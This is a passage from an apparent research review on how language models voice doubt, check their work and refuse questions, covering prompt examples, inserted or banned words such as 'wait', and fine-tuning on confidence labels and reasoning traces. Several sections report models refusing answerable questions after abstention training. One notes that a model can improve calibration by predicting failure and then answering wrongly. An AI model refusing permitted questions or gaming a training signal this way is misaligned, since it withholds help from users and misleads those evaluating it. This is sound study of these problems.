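Models that already reason at length can become less accurate when their prompts include examples of reasoning. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, the researchers searched a collection of 114,000 worked examples for the most similar ones and put up to three in the prompt, including DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. One example lowered accuracy on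 AIME by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1–5%, and three lowered it by 4–8%. Even two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had trained on reasoning in the same style, did worse.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways the examples misled the models. In one, a model treats the new problem as if it were the example and copies the example's steps. In the other, it fails to carry over the method that would have helped. They illustrate the second with a problem about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The example in the prompt had turned a rule about neighbours into an explicit list of forbidden pairs. Listing the forbidden groups of three would have solved the new problem, but the model wrongly simplified the rule to "no two chosen chairs are adjacent".

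Wang and colleagues' illustration of copying is less convincing. The task concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example in the prompt split the same digits into two groups that each added up to about 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The model may have reached this conclusion by copying, but it is correct, although Wang and colleagues count it as a mistake that ignores the rules of divisibility. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Since they add up to 36, their difference must also be even, so it is either 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but the four smallest digits add up to 10, so the difference must be 0 and each sum must be 18.

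Two remedies support the general diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues removed the example after the model wrote its trace but before it answered, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed below the level without examples. They then had the model compare the example problem with the new one, write down which ideas carried over, and solve the new problem without seeing the example's trace. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME from 42% to 48%. Some of that gain may come from the additional computation, because a majority vote among three independent attempts reached 46.7% without examples.

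These results concern accuracy, which barely changed in Yoon and colleagues' prompted models, so they do not directly contradict that work. Copying was also less of a risk in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, because they chose their traces at random, and a trace about one trivia question contains little that a model could mistake for the answer to another. Wang and colleagues instead chose examples that resembled the problem, and their models already had a way of reasoning that the examples could disrupt. An example of doubt therefore seems safest when it comes from a different problem and the model reading it does not already check its own work.

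Examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less reliable. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of examples given to LLaMA models and measured confidence by the probability of the answer token. With one example, LLaMA-30B's accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews rose from 61% to 93%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy reached 96% and the error fell back to 0.080.

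Adding more examples did not always reverse the rise in calibration error. On a test of common-sense questions, the error rose from 0.048 with no examples to 0.232 with one, and was 0.289 with eight. But on a news-sorting task, a single example cut the error from 0.261 to 0.043. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary worked answers that were not meant to show doubt. Their results suggest that a few confident examples in a prompt can raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy, which is a reason to include some doubt in the examples.

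### Inserting doubt

Inserted words can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to its own uncertainty. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 phrases to trivia questions, so that the model had to complete a sentence such as "I think it's…". GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after phrases of doubt and 40% after phrases of certainty. On TriviaQA, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". It scored 63% with no added phrase, so both phrases lowered its accuracy.

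Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in a widely used set of training text. In that text, phrases of doubt tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, and phrases of certainty in the questions. GPT-3 may therefore have continued each phrase the way such text usually does. On three of the four question sets, it also gave correct answers slightly less probability after phrases of doubt than after phrases of certainty. Better answers after a hedge do not show that a model has used any sense of its own uncertainty.

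Kim and colleagues inserted expressions of doubt into models' own reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which rarely produce text questioning their own work, and collected eight attempts at each problem from three mathematics tests. They kept the wrong attempts, cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, and let the model continue. In some runs they first added a short phrase, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." The phrases did not indicate the location or type of error. Kim and colleagues report that adding such a phrase recovered around 15% of the failed attempts.

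Some of these attempts would have recovered without the doubt phrase, because a model that continues from the 20% mark may not have made its mistake yet and might avoid it by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore also let the model continue from each cut with nothing added. Only the difference in recovery rate between these control runs and the runs with a doubt phrase can be attributed to the phrase, and they do not state whether they subtracted the control rate to get the 15%. The evidence is clearest at the latest cuts. At 90%, recovery without a phrase was close to zero, while attempts with a phrase still recovered at a noticeably higher rate.

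The control accounts for the benefit of a second chance, but not for the possibility that any interruption would help. Kim and colleagues did not insert a neutral phrase, such as "Let me go on", or a reassuring one, such as "This looks right." Any remark might break a model out of a loop, and loops were common in these models' failures. In the sphere problem described earlier, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base kept repeating the same algebraic identity. Different expressions of doubt gave similar results, so the exact wording mattered little, but a comparison with other kinds of remark would show whether the doubt itself mattered.

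Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, got much weaker results from a similar intervention. They gave eight models a total of 1,560 mathematics problems and added one of four prompts to each wrong answer: "Wait!", "Hmm", "Let's check it again!" or "Something is wrong here." Most of the models corrected fewer than 5% of their wrong answers. The best result at any sampling temperature was 12%, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after "Hmm". After "Let's check it again!", some models trained with reinforcement learning corrected as few as 0.14% of their errors.

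The studies differ in where the doubt appears. Zhang and colleagues added it after a finished answer. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that this placement will cause trouble, because the model may treat its own conclusion as evidence. Kim and colleagues interrupted the attempt earlier, although their cut at 90% came close to the end. The studies also used different problems. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, recovery was highest on the easiest test and lowest on AIME, and nearly half of Zhang and colleagues' problems came from a collection of olympiad-level questions.

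The scoring could explain even more of the difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues drew four continuations from each cut, and their definition of the recovery rate doesn't specify whether one success out of four counted as a recovery. If it did, and each continuation had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed in 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15% of cases. The two studies could then have found much the same ability to correct errors but reported different rates.

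Zhang and colleagues' figures are also hard to interpret on their own, because they had no control for the effect of getting a second attempt. Their best performer, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 17% on AIME 2024 in their tests but 50% in Kim and colleagues'. Such a large gap suggests that the settings differed, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had a tighter limit on answer length. If some of the answers marked wrong were unfinished, "Hmm" may have helped by letting the model finish them.

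### Banning words of doubt

The opposite experiment is to stop a model from writing such words. A language model scores every possible next token, and researchers can lower the scores of chosen words until the model almost never writes them. Kim and colleagues did this with nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and performance fell by around 10%.

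The ban did not fully remove the behaviour, because the models sometimes substituted other phrases, such as "hold on" for "wait", "let me verify" for "let me check", and "another way to see this" for "alternatively". The loss of 10% may therefore understate how much these models depend on expressing doubt. It may also overstate it, because banning any common words forces a model into unfamiliar phrasing. Banning nine equally common words unrelated to doubt would have shown how much this effect lowers performance.

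Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words and found little loss in performance. Their method, NOWAIT, bans most of the same words, along with ordinary ones such as "but", "now" and "any". They tested it on three models that they say were trained with reinforcement learning, and ran each test five times. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems in the table are easier than those from AIME.

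| Model | AMC 2023, without → with ban | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% |

The traces became 13–31% shorter. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and every change in the AIME columns is about one problem per run or less. Wang and colleagues also counted an attempt as wrong if the model was still reasoning after 32,768 tokens. Shorter traces are less likely to hit that limit, which may have hidden some of the harm the ban did to the reasoning.

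These models kept checking their work without the banned words. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B normally interrupted itself repeatedly with phrases such as "let me check again" and derived essentially the same algebra five times. Under the ban, it stopped repeating the algebra but still made the two checks that mattered, discarding a false solution to the equation and testing the remaining one against both original equations.

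The conflict with Kim and colleagues is smaller once we account for how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues also tried the ban on three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation. These models lost about as much accuracy as Qwen3-32B on the easy AMC problems, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kim and colleagues had tested only distilled models, so both studies found that distilled models perform worse when they cannot write words of doubt.

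Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model depend on the structure of the traces it learned from, so removing the keywords disrupts its reasoning. This agrees with the theory of imitation, since a model that has only seen checks follow the word "wait" may rely on that word to start one. A model trained with rewards for right answers has also practised on its own attempts, and may be able to start a check in several ways.

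The comparison cannot establish that reinforcement learning protects a model from the ban, because the distilled Qwen3 models were also smaller, with 4 to 14 billion parameters against 32 billion. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since one of Kim and colleagues' distilled models also had 32 billion. But reinforcement learning did not protect every model. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images and which Wang and colleagues also class as a product of reinforcement learning, fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual test under the ban. The division between distilled and reinforcement-learning models is also rough, since a model can learn from demonstrations before it learns from rewards. A clean test would train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another with reinforcement learning, then ban the same words for both.

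### An ability is not yet a habit

If changing only the text improves a model's behaviour, the model must already have had the ability to behave that way. Yoon and colleagues' three traces contained no facts about the new questions, so GLM-4 already had whatever it used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The phrase "Wait, is that correct?" contained no information about the mistake the Qwen3 models had made. If it did more than interrupt them, they could already find some of their errors when prompted to look. A failure is less informative, because the models that didn't respond to Zhang and colleagues' four prompts might have responded to a different one.

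An epistemic habit also requires a model to use the ability regularly and at suitable moments. In the insertion experiments, the researchers chose the moments, adding doubt only to attempts they knew had failed. Suppose a model solves 80 out of 100 problems, and a phrase of doubt corrects 15% of the 20 failures, a gain of three answers. If the phrase appeared in every attempt, spoiling three of the 80 right answers, or just under 4%, would cancel that gain. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report what their phrases did to right answers, so their recovery rates cannot show whether a model that doubted itself in every attempt would do better overall.

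Yoon and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to a test of habit, because examples in a prompt don't specify when the model should express doubt. Their models assigned confidence more sensibly across hundreds of questions without being told which answers to doubt. But the examples were in the prompt every time, as were the 50 examples of stated confidence that Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3. To find out whether a model has acquired a habit from demonstrations, researchers have to remove the demonstrations and check whether the behaviour remains, which is possible only if the model's weights have changed.

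## Fine-tuning on stated confidence and on refusals to answer

Researchers who fine-tune models to express doubt usually avoid the mismatch described earlier by building the training examples from a record of what the model itself got right and wrong.

### Labels from the model's own answers

Researchers usually ask the model each training question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and grade the answers against a key. They then turn the share of correct answers into a confidence label. If nine out of ten answers are correct, the training example might give the answer followed by "90%" or "very likely". If only one is correct, the label might be "10%" or "very unlikely", or the example might replace the answer with "I don't know". The researchers then fine-tune the model on these examples.

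Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model gets a question right half the time, ten samples will include four to six right answers in about two thirds of cases. In the other third, the label will be at least 20 percentage points off. These errors partly cancel out over many similar questions.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the recipe, used one model answer per question. Each training example gave the correct answer from the key, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right or "I am unsure" if it had not. The unsure examples still trained the model to state facts it had got wrong, although followed by "I am unsure". A variant sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. Choosing these labels requires no grading, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times learns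 to say "I am sure".

R-Tuning was better than ordinary fine-tuning at ranking right answers above wrong ones in ten of twelve comparisons, as measured by average precision. Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87–99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But those sets contained no answerable questions, so these rates don't measure how often the models refused needlessly.

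In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) wanted more than two levels of confidence. They sampled four answers per question from Google's Gemini 1.0 models and asked the model whether each answer was true. The raw score was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false". Using a small set of graded answers, they converted each raw score into the accuracy of answers with similar scores. They then matched that accuracy to a phrase expressing uncertainty, based on a survey of how people interpret such phrases. The conversion can correct miscalibration but cannot rank answers better than the raw scores did, so discrimination still depends on the model's self-assessment.

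After fine-tuning, the phrases were well calibrated on new questions from the same two datasets. They worked best when placed after the answer, where the model can use what it has just written. Chaudhry and colleagues left out a third dataset, TruthfulQA, because the model was poor at judging its own answers there even after the correction. Its questions cover common misconceptions, which a model may repeat with confidence.

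*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) chose R-Tuning because it is still widely used. Some later methods add a second stage of training after fine-tuning. In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning teaches the model the standard wording of a refusal, and training on pairs of better and worse responses then adjusts when the model uses it. Abstain-R1 and KARL use rewards instead. This split between the two stages resembles the one Schulman proposed.

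Another change was to label individual facts, since the model may have learned only some of the facts in a long answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split each example answer into claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers to each question. They kept a claim if the model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. Another model then rewrote the example without the claims that failed this test, or turned it into a refusal if too little remained.

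They also varied the facts in the ordinary answers while keeping the number of refusals at 302 out of 2,079 examples. When all the claims in the answers were known to the model, it refused to write 214 of 500 biographies. It refused 13 when half the claims were unknown, and 4 when all were. The known-only answers also contained more claims, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. This supports Schulman's argument, since answers with unknown facts largely cancelled the effect of the refusal examples.

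### Training a check that ends in a refusal

The methods above teach a model to state its doubt but not how to investigate it. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) adds an investigation step with VeriFY, a method that trains a model on traces in which it answers a trivia question, asks itself a probing question and checks whether its answers agree.

Suppose the model being trained answers "Jane Austen" when asked who wrote *Middlemarch*. A stronger model writes a probing question, such as "Which English author published *Middlemarch* in 1871?", and the first model, without seeing its earlier answer, answers "George Eliot". It then answers the original question again with the probing question and answer in view, and again gives George Eliot. The stronger model judges the first and last answers inconsistent, so the trace ends in a refusal, even though the last answer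 was right. Because the check replaces a wrong answer with an abstention, it is not corrective in the sense used here.

Altinisik and colleagues keep only traces in which a right first answer was judged "consistent" or a wrong one "inconsistent". Training on a wrong answer could reinforce it, so they also leave wrong answers out of the training loss. The model still reads a wrong answer such as "Jane Austen" as context, but is not trained to write it. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to the last wrong answer in the trace.

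The table shows results for one of the eight models, Gemma-2-9B, on new trivia questions. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning the model to decline questions it had got wrong. "Sampling" means the model gets no extra training but attempts each question several times and refuses if its answers disagree.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined, original model was right | Other questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
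| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Sampling | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 10.2% |
| VeriFY, nothing masked | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

VeriFY without masking made about as many errors as refusal training, but its rate of correct answers was 6 points higher. It was therefore better at choosing which questions to decline, not just more willing to answer.

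Across the eight models, span masking cut wrong answers by 34–76%, but the models also declined to answer some questions they had answered correctly before training. These made up 4.5–9.2% of all questions. In the paper's terms, recall fell by 6–15%, more than the 0.4–5.7% given in its abstract. The true loss may be somewhat smaller, since some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

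Sampling did almost as well as VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B, so the main benefit of training that model was avoiding repeated attempts. Qwen2.5-3B gained much more from training. It gave only 15% right answers with sampling, because small models often failed to judge whether their answers agreed, compared with 52% using VeriFY with span masking.

The behaviour learned with span masking also carried over to new datasets better than plain refusals did. After refusal training, Gemma-2-9B answered 83% of the trivia questions it knew the answers to, but only 42% of such questions on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. With span masking, it answered 94% on trivia and 82% on HotpotQA. Even so, only 54% of the answers it gave on HotpotQA were right, compared with 44% for the original model.

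The traces had to come from a related model. Gemma-2-9B declined 15% of questions after training on its own traces, but only 1.5% after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B. Under the mismatch argument, Gemma should have refused the wrong questions after training on Qwen's traces, but it refused almost none. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently, so the signals in one family's traces do not match another's.

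These results do not show that the trained model uses its check. Because of the filter, every judgement in the training traces is correct about whether the first answer was right. The model could therefore have learned to predict the judgement from how familiar the question seems, ignoring the probing question. Researchers could test for this by altering the probing answer and seeing whether the final decision changes, much as Zhao and colleagues altered the steps before a self-check.

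### Confidence numbers that also produce self-checking

Training a model to state its confidence can also affect how it checks its answers, though the two skills seem to need separate training. For the workshop paper *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of about 750 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They labelled each problem with the share of solutions that were correct, then trained two small models to write this number after their own solution. The training loss covered only the number and its tags, so the models never had to imitate any reasoning, including self-checks.

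| Model and test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.539 → 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 |
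| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.541 → 0.616 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence on GSM8K was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training improved this separation on GSM8K and also improved it, though less, on harder math problems (MATH-500) and science questions (ARC-Challenge). Qwen barely improved on MATH-500.

Llama also began to check its work more often. Phrases such as "recalculate" and "let me double-check" marked self-checks in 20% of its GSM8K solutions, up from under 1.5%, and these checks were more common when its confidence was low. The same weights produce the stated confidence and the reasoning, so training on one can change the other. Learning to predict failure may have made the model's uncertainty more available during reasoning, and so triggered checks it could already make. In the psychologists'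 terms, this would be better monitoring leading to better control.

A test with random labels gives this idea some support. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence numbers at random, about four fifths of the gains in length and accuracy on GSM8K disappeared, so the longer reasoning depended mostly on labels that reflected the model's real success rate. About two thirds of the improvement in calibration error remained, presumably because training on even random numbers made the model less sure overall. The test measured the length of the reasoning but not how often the model checked itself.

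The model's calibration was similar when it stated its confidence before solving the problem, so it does not seem to have needed hesitant wording in its own solution as a clue to give a low number.

The checks may have helped little. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.7 points while 20% of solutions contained a check, so even if checks produced the entire gain, they helped a net of only about one in seven or eight of the solutions that contained them. Jang and colleagues also found that some low-confidence solutions fell into long, repetitive loops, so the checks may include some of the aimless repetition that Kim and colleagues saw in untrained models.

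The link between the two habits also looks incomplete. Jang and colleagues took 226 GSM8K problems on which the model gave a confidence of 30 or less, told it that its confidence was low, and asked it to try another approach. Accuracy rose by 21–56 points, depending on the confidence level. The model's low confidence had apparently signaled errors that it could have done more to correct in its first answers, though a second attempt without that prompt might also have raised accuracy.

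Training a model to state its confidence can make its reasoning worse. When the model gave its confidence before the solution and nothing penalised changes to the reasoning, accuracy fell below that of the model without this training. Under these conditions, a model can improve its calibration by predicting that it will fail and then answering incorrectly.

### Too few refusals and too many

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a search agent, a model that looks up documents before it answers, on examples from a stronger model. They varied the share of those examples that ended in a refusal, and tested the agent on questions that require several searches.

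| Refusals in the training data | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |

Tripling the share of refusals in the training data did not make the agent refuse more often, and it still answered more than a third of the questions wrongly. The few refusals it made mostly replaced wrong answers. With 10% refusals in the data, wrong answers fell by 10.4 percentage points and right answers by only half a point.

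The example refusals came from the stronger model rather than from the agent's own record, so the agent may have learned to recognise situations in which its teacher gave up, such as a search that returns nothing relevant. If about one in nine test questions leads to such a situation, the refusal rate would stay near 11% however many examples the agent has seen. The agent's other failures, such as misreading a document, would not trigger a refusal. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both the steady refusal rate and the good placement of the refusals.

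Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in image-reading models. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested three models on 900 questions that could not be answered from their images, some because they rested on a false premise. Before fine-tuning, the models refused 14–35% of the questions. Afterwards they refused 88–95%, and almost 100% if they were also prompted to decline when the evidence was insufficient.

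Many of these responses were not clean refusals, so a high refusal rate can include many guesses. In the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, 28% of responses mixed a refusal with an attempted answer, and the share rose to 31% with the added instruction. Even if the model's 88% refusal rate without the instruction includes all the mixed responses, 60% of its responses were still clean refusals, far more than before training.

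The reasons for refusing also became uniform. Before training, 48 of this model's 125 refusals gave no clear reason. After training, all 789 cited a lack of evidence in the image or a similar problem with the question. The model learned to give the right kind of reason, but a stock reason is weak evidence that it recognised what is missing from a particular image.

### A pattern or a boundary

A model fine-tuned to abstain may learn to decline questions with some recognisable feature, such as an unfamiliar name, an empty search result or the style of a particular test, instead of learning the limits of its knowledge and declining the questions it would get wrong. It then refuses too little if the feature is rarer than its errors, and too much if the feature also appears in questions it could answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, lists both as known failures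 of fine-tuning models to abstain.

Refusal rates cannot prove that a model has merely learned a pattern, because a model that can recognize the limits of its knowledge could still refuse too often or too rarely. Better evidence is which kinds of error it avoids by refusing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of factual error. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may name a random city as her birthplace. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. To tell these errors apart, the researchers stopped the model from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change indicated an error based on association.

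They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made errors of the Brenda Johnston kind, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It refused 82% of new questions where it would have made such an error, but only 28% of those where it would have made an error of the Obama kind and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The model had thus learned to detect when it had little information about a subject, but not to distinguish false associations from facts.

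After training on the Obama kind of error, the model refused only 33% of new cases. The information needed to recognize these errors may be hard to find in the model. Classifiers trained on its internal activity separated them from right answers with an AUROC of at most 0.69, compared with up to 0.93 for errors about unfamiliar subjects. This limit could affect reward-based training too. It also explains why a model's agreement with itself is an imperfect source of labels, since a strong false association can produce the same wrong answer every time.

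The pattern can even be an instruction in the prompt. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero when the instruction was removed from all the test prompts.

Tests that pair unanswerable questions with answerable ones help show whether a model refuses selectively or just refuses more often. Becker and colleagues used three such tests, with equal numbers of each kind of question. FalseQA contains questions with false premises, NEC asks about invented concepts, and RefuNQ replaces words in real questions with invented ones. The reported precision and recall imply the following refusal rates after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning without unknown claims.

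| Test | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary → known claims only | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Much of the large improvement on RefuNQ's unanswerable questions came from the model refusing more readily in general, as the results on answerable questions show. If a refusal counts as low confidence and an answer as high confidence, AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.66 on RefuNQ and from 0.66 to 0.70 on NEC, and fell from 0.73 to 0.71 on FalseQA.

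Suresh and colleagues included some answerable requests in their tests of image-reading models. None of the fine-tuned models refused to describe an image, so they had not learned to refuse everything. Their accuracy on a general test of reasoning about images did not change detectably. But a request to describe a photo is easy to tell apart from a question about a detail the photo does not show. A harder test would ask two similar questions about the same photo, such as the colour of a woman's coat, which is visible, and the colour of her car, which is not.

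Pairing has a limit, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Becker and colleagues' small model refused 47% of the answerable questions in RefuNQ, but it probably didn't know the answers to some of them, and refusing those was appropriate. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) addresses this by testing models in two passes. Models may decline questions in the first pass but must answer those questions in the second, which shows whether they would have been right.

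Training data can also include pairs of similar prompts where the model should refuse only one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests for political persuasion, and added legitimate requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. The model refused fewer legitimate requests, but also missed slightly more of the harmful ones. Recognising harm is a different task from recognising ignorance, but the same approach could make an unfamiliar name or a familiar style of question a less reliable cue for refusing.

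## Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, intact and altered

Training examples that teach a model to state its confidence or refuse to answer usually end in a short verdict, whereas a single reasoning trace may express doubt hundreds of times. A model that learns from such traces quickly picks up their style. To find out what else it learns, researchers alter the traces before training and see which changes make the model worse at solving problems.

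### How little data it takes

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 solved mathematics and programming problems. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (from 5 to 17 of the 30 problems). Adjusting fewer than 5% of the weights worked about as well as adjusting all of them, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the model learned a pattern of reasoning rather than new knowledge.

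Before training, the model hardly ever used what Li and colleagues call reasoning keywords, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "let me check". After training on only 4,618 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, it used an average of 143 per answer on AIME.

Kim and colleagues used even less data, a public collection of 800 traces called LIMO, in which "wait" appears 77 times per trace on average. After training on LIMO, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base all improved on AIME 2024. The largest improvement was 2.6-fold, which corresponds to going from 5 right answers to 13 on the test's 30 problems. Eight hundred examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so they describe voicing doubt as a linguistic habit that a model can pick up easily. More data may add little, since accuracy levelled off after about 1,000 examples in a similar experiment in *Hint Tuning*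 (2026).

The student model also picks up its teacher's vocabulary. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model's word frequencies on AIME closely resembled those of DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues' student models relied mainly on "wait" and seldom wrote "perhaps", which is rare in LIMO.

Smaller Qwen3 models tended to write more words of doubt than larger ones, although all were trained on the same LIMO traces, so the amount of doubt depends partly on the student model. Kim and colleagues think the words reflect the student's own uncertainty, because the problems are harder for smaller models.

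However, harder problems also lead to longer answers, which have room for more of every word. Li and colleagues' student used 32 keywords per answer on MATH-500 and 143 on the much harder AIME, but its AIME answers were nearly four times as long, so the rate only rose from 9 to 11 per 1,000 tokens. Another set of counts in the same paper implies a larger rise, from 11 to 16. The student may mostly be expressing doubt at a steady rate, however long it reasons. Answer length may also be poorly matched to difficulty, since Hu and colleagues found that it followed difficulty less closely in distilled students than in their teacher.

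### Why the same traces harm some students

Several other models of similar size and initial accuracy became substantially worse after Kim and colleagues trained them on LIMO. To explain this, the researchers measured the probability each model had assigned to "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the traces. These words were less probable than most tokens but still plausible for the models that improved, and far less plausible for those that got worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model must already be close to writing this way before a small dataset can teach it to do so.

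Supervised fine-tuning would have changed the unprepared models most at the tokens they were least likely to produce. But a model that assigns low probability to "wait" may also assign low probability to everything else in a long, rambling trace. Kim and colleagues' comparison therefore cannot show that the words of doubt were the obstacle.

Other studies suggest that the whole trace matters. In *Hint Tuning*, a model learned better from its own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, which used different notation and a different level of detail. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces could be better training material than correct human-written ones, even when their final answers were wrong. It attributes this partly to the model-written traces being closer to how the model being trained already writes, and partly to the many correct steps they still contained.

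Li and colleagues point to a different limit. They trained eight models on the 17,000 R1 traces, and seven improved noticeably. A trained model solved about as many olympiad problems as the untrained model would have solved with 2 to 16 attempts at each, counting any correct attempt as a success. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% even with eight attempts, and it gained little from training. The traces seem to have made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve sometimes. Kim and colleagues' unsuccessful students might have had few such problems, because models with similar accuracy on single attempts can differ in accuracy over many.

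Part of the decline may also come from how Kim and colleagues tested the models. They scored each untrained model at the better of two temperatures but always tested the LIMO-trained models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token. That setting lowers the scores of models that reason at length. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 50% at temperature 0 and 80% at the best setting. The test therefore probably understates the gains and may exaggerate the losses.

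### Altering what the student reads

Li and colleagues made several altered versions of the 4,618 QwQ traces and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. A "step" here is a stretch of reasoning that ends where the model backtracks, checks itself or otherwise changes direction. When they altered steps, they left the written solution at the end of each example unchanged.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
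|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Intact | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| All keywords removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7% | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 10.0% | 44.5% |

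The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.

Removing every keyword lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Removing a fifth of them lowered scores by 4.0 points and removing half by 0.4, so differences of this size are probably noise. A student evidently does not need "wait" or "let me check" in a trace to benefit from it. Li and colleagues do not report whether the student trained on traces without any keywords still used such words in its own answers.

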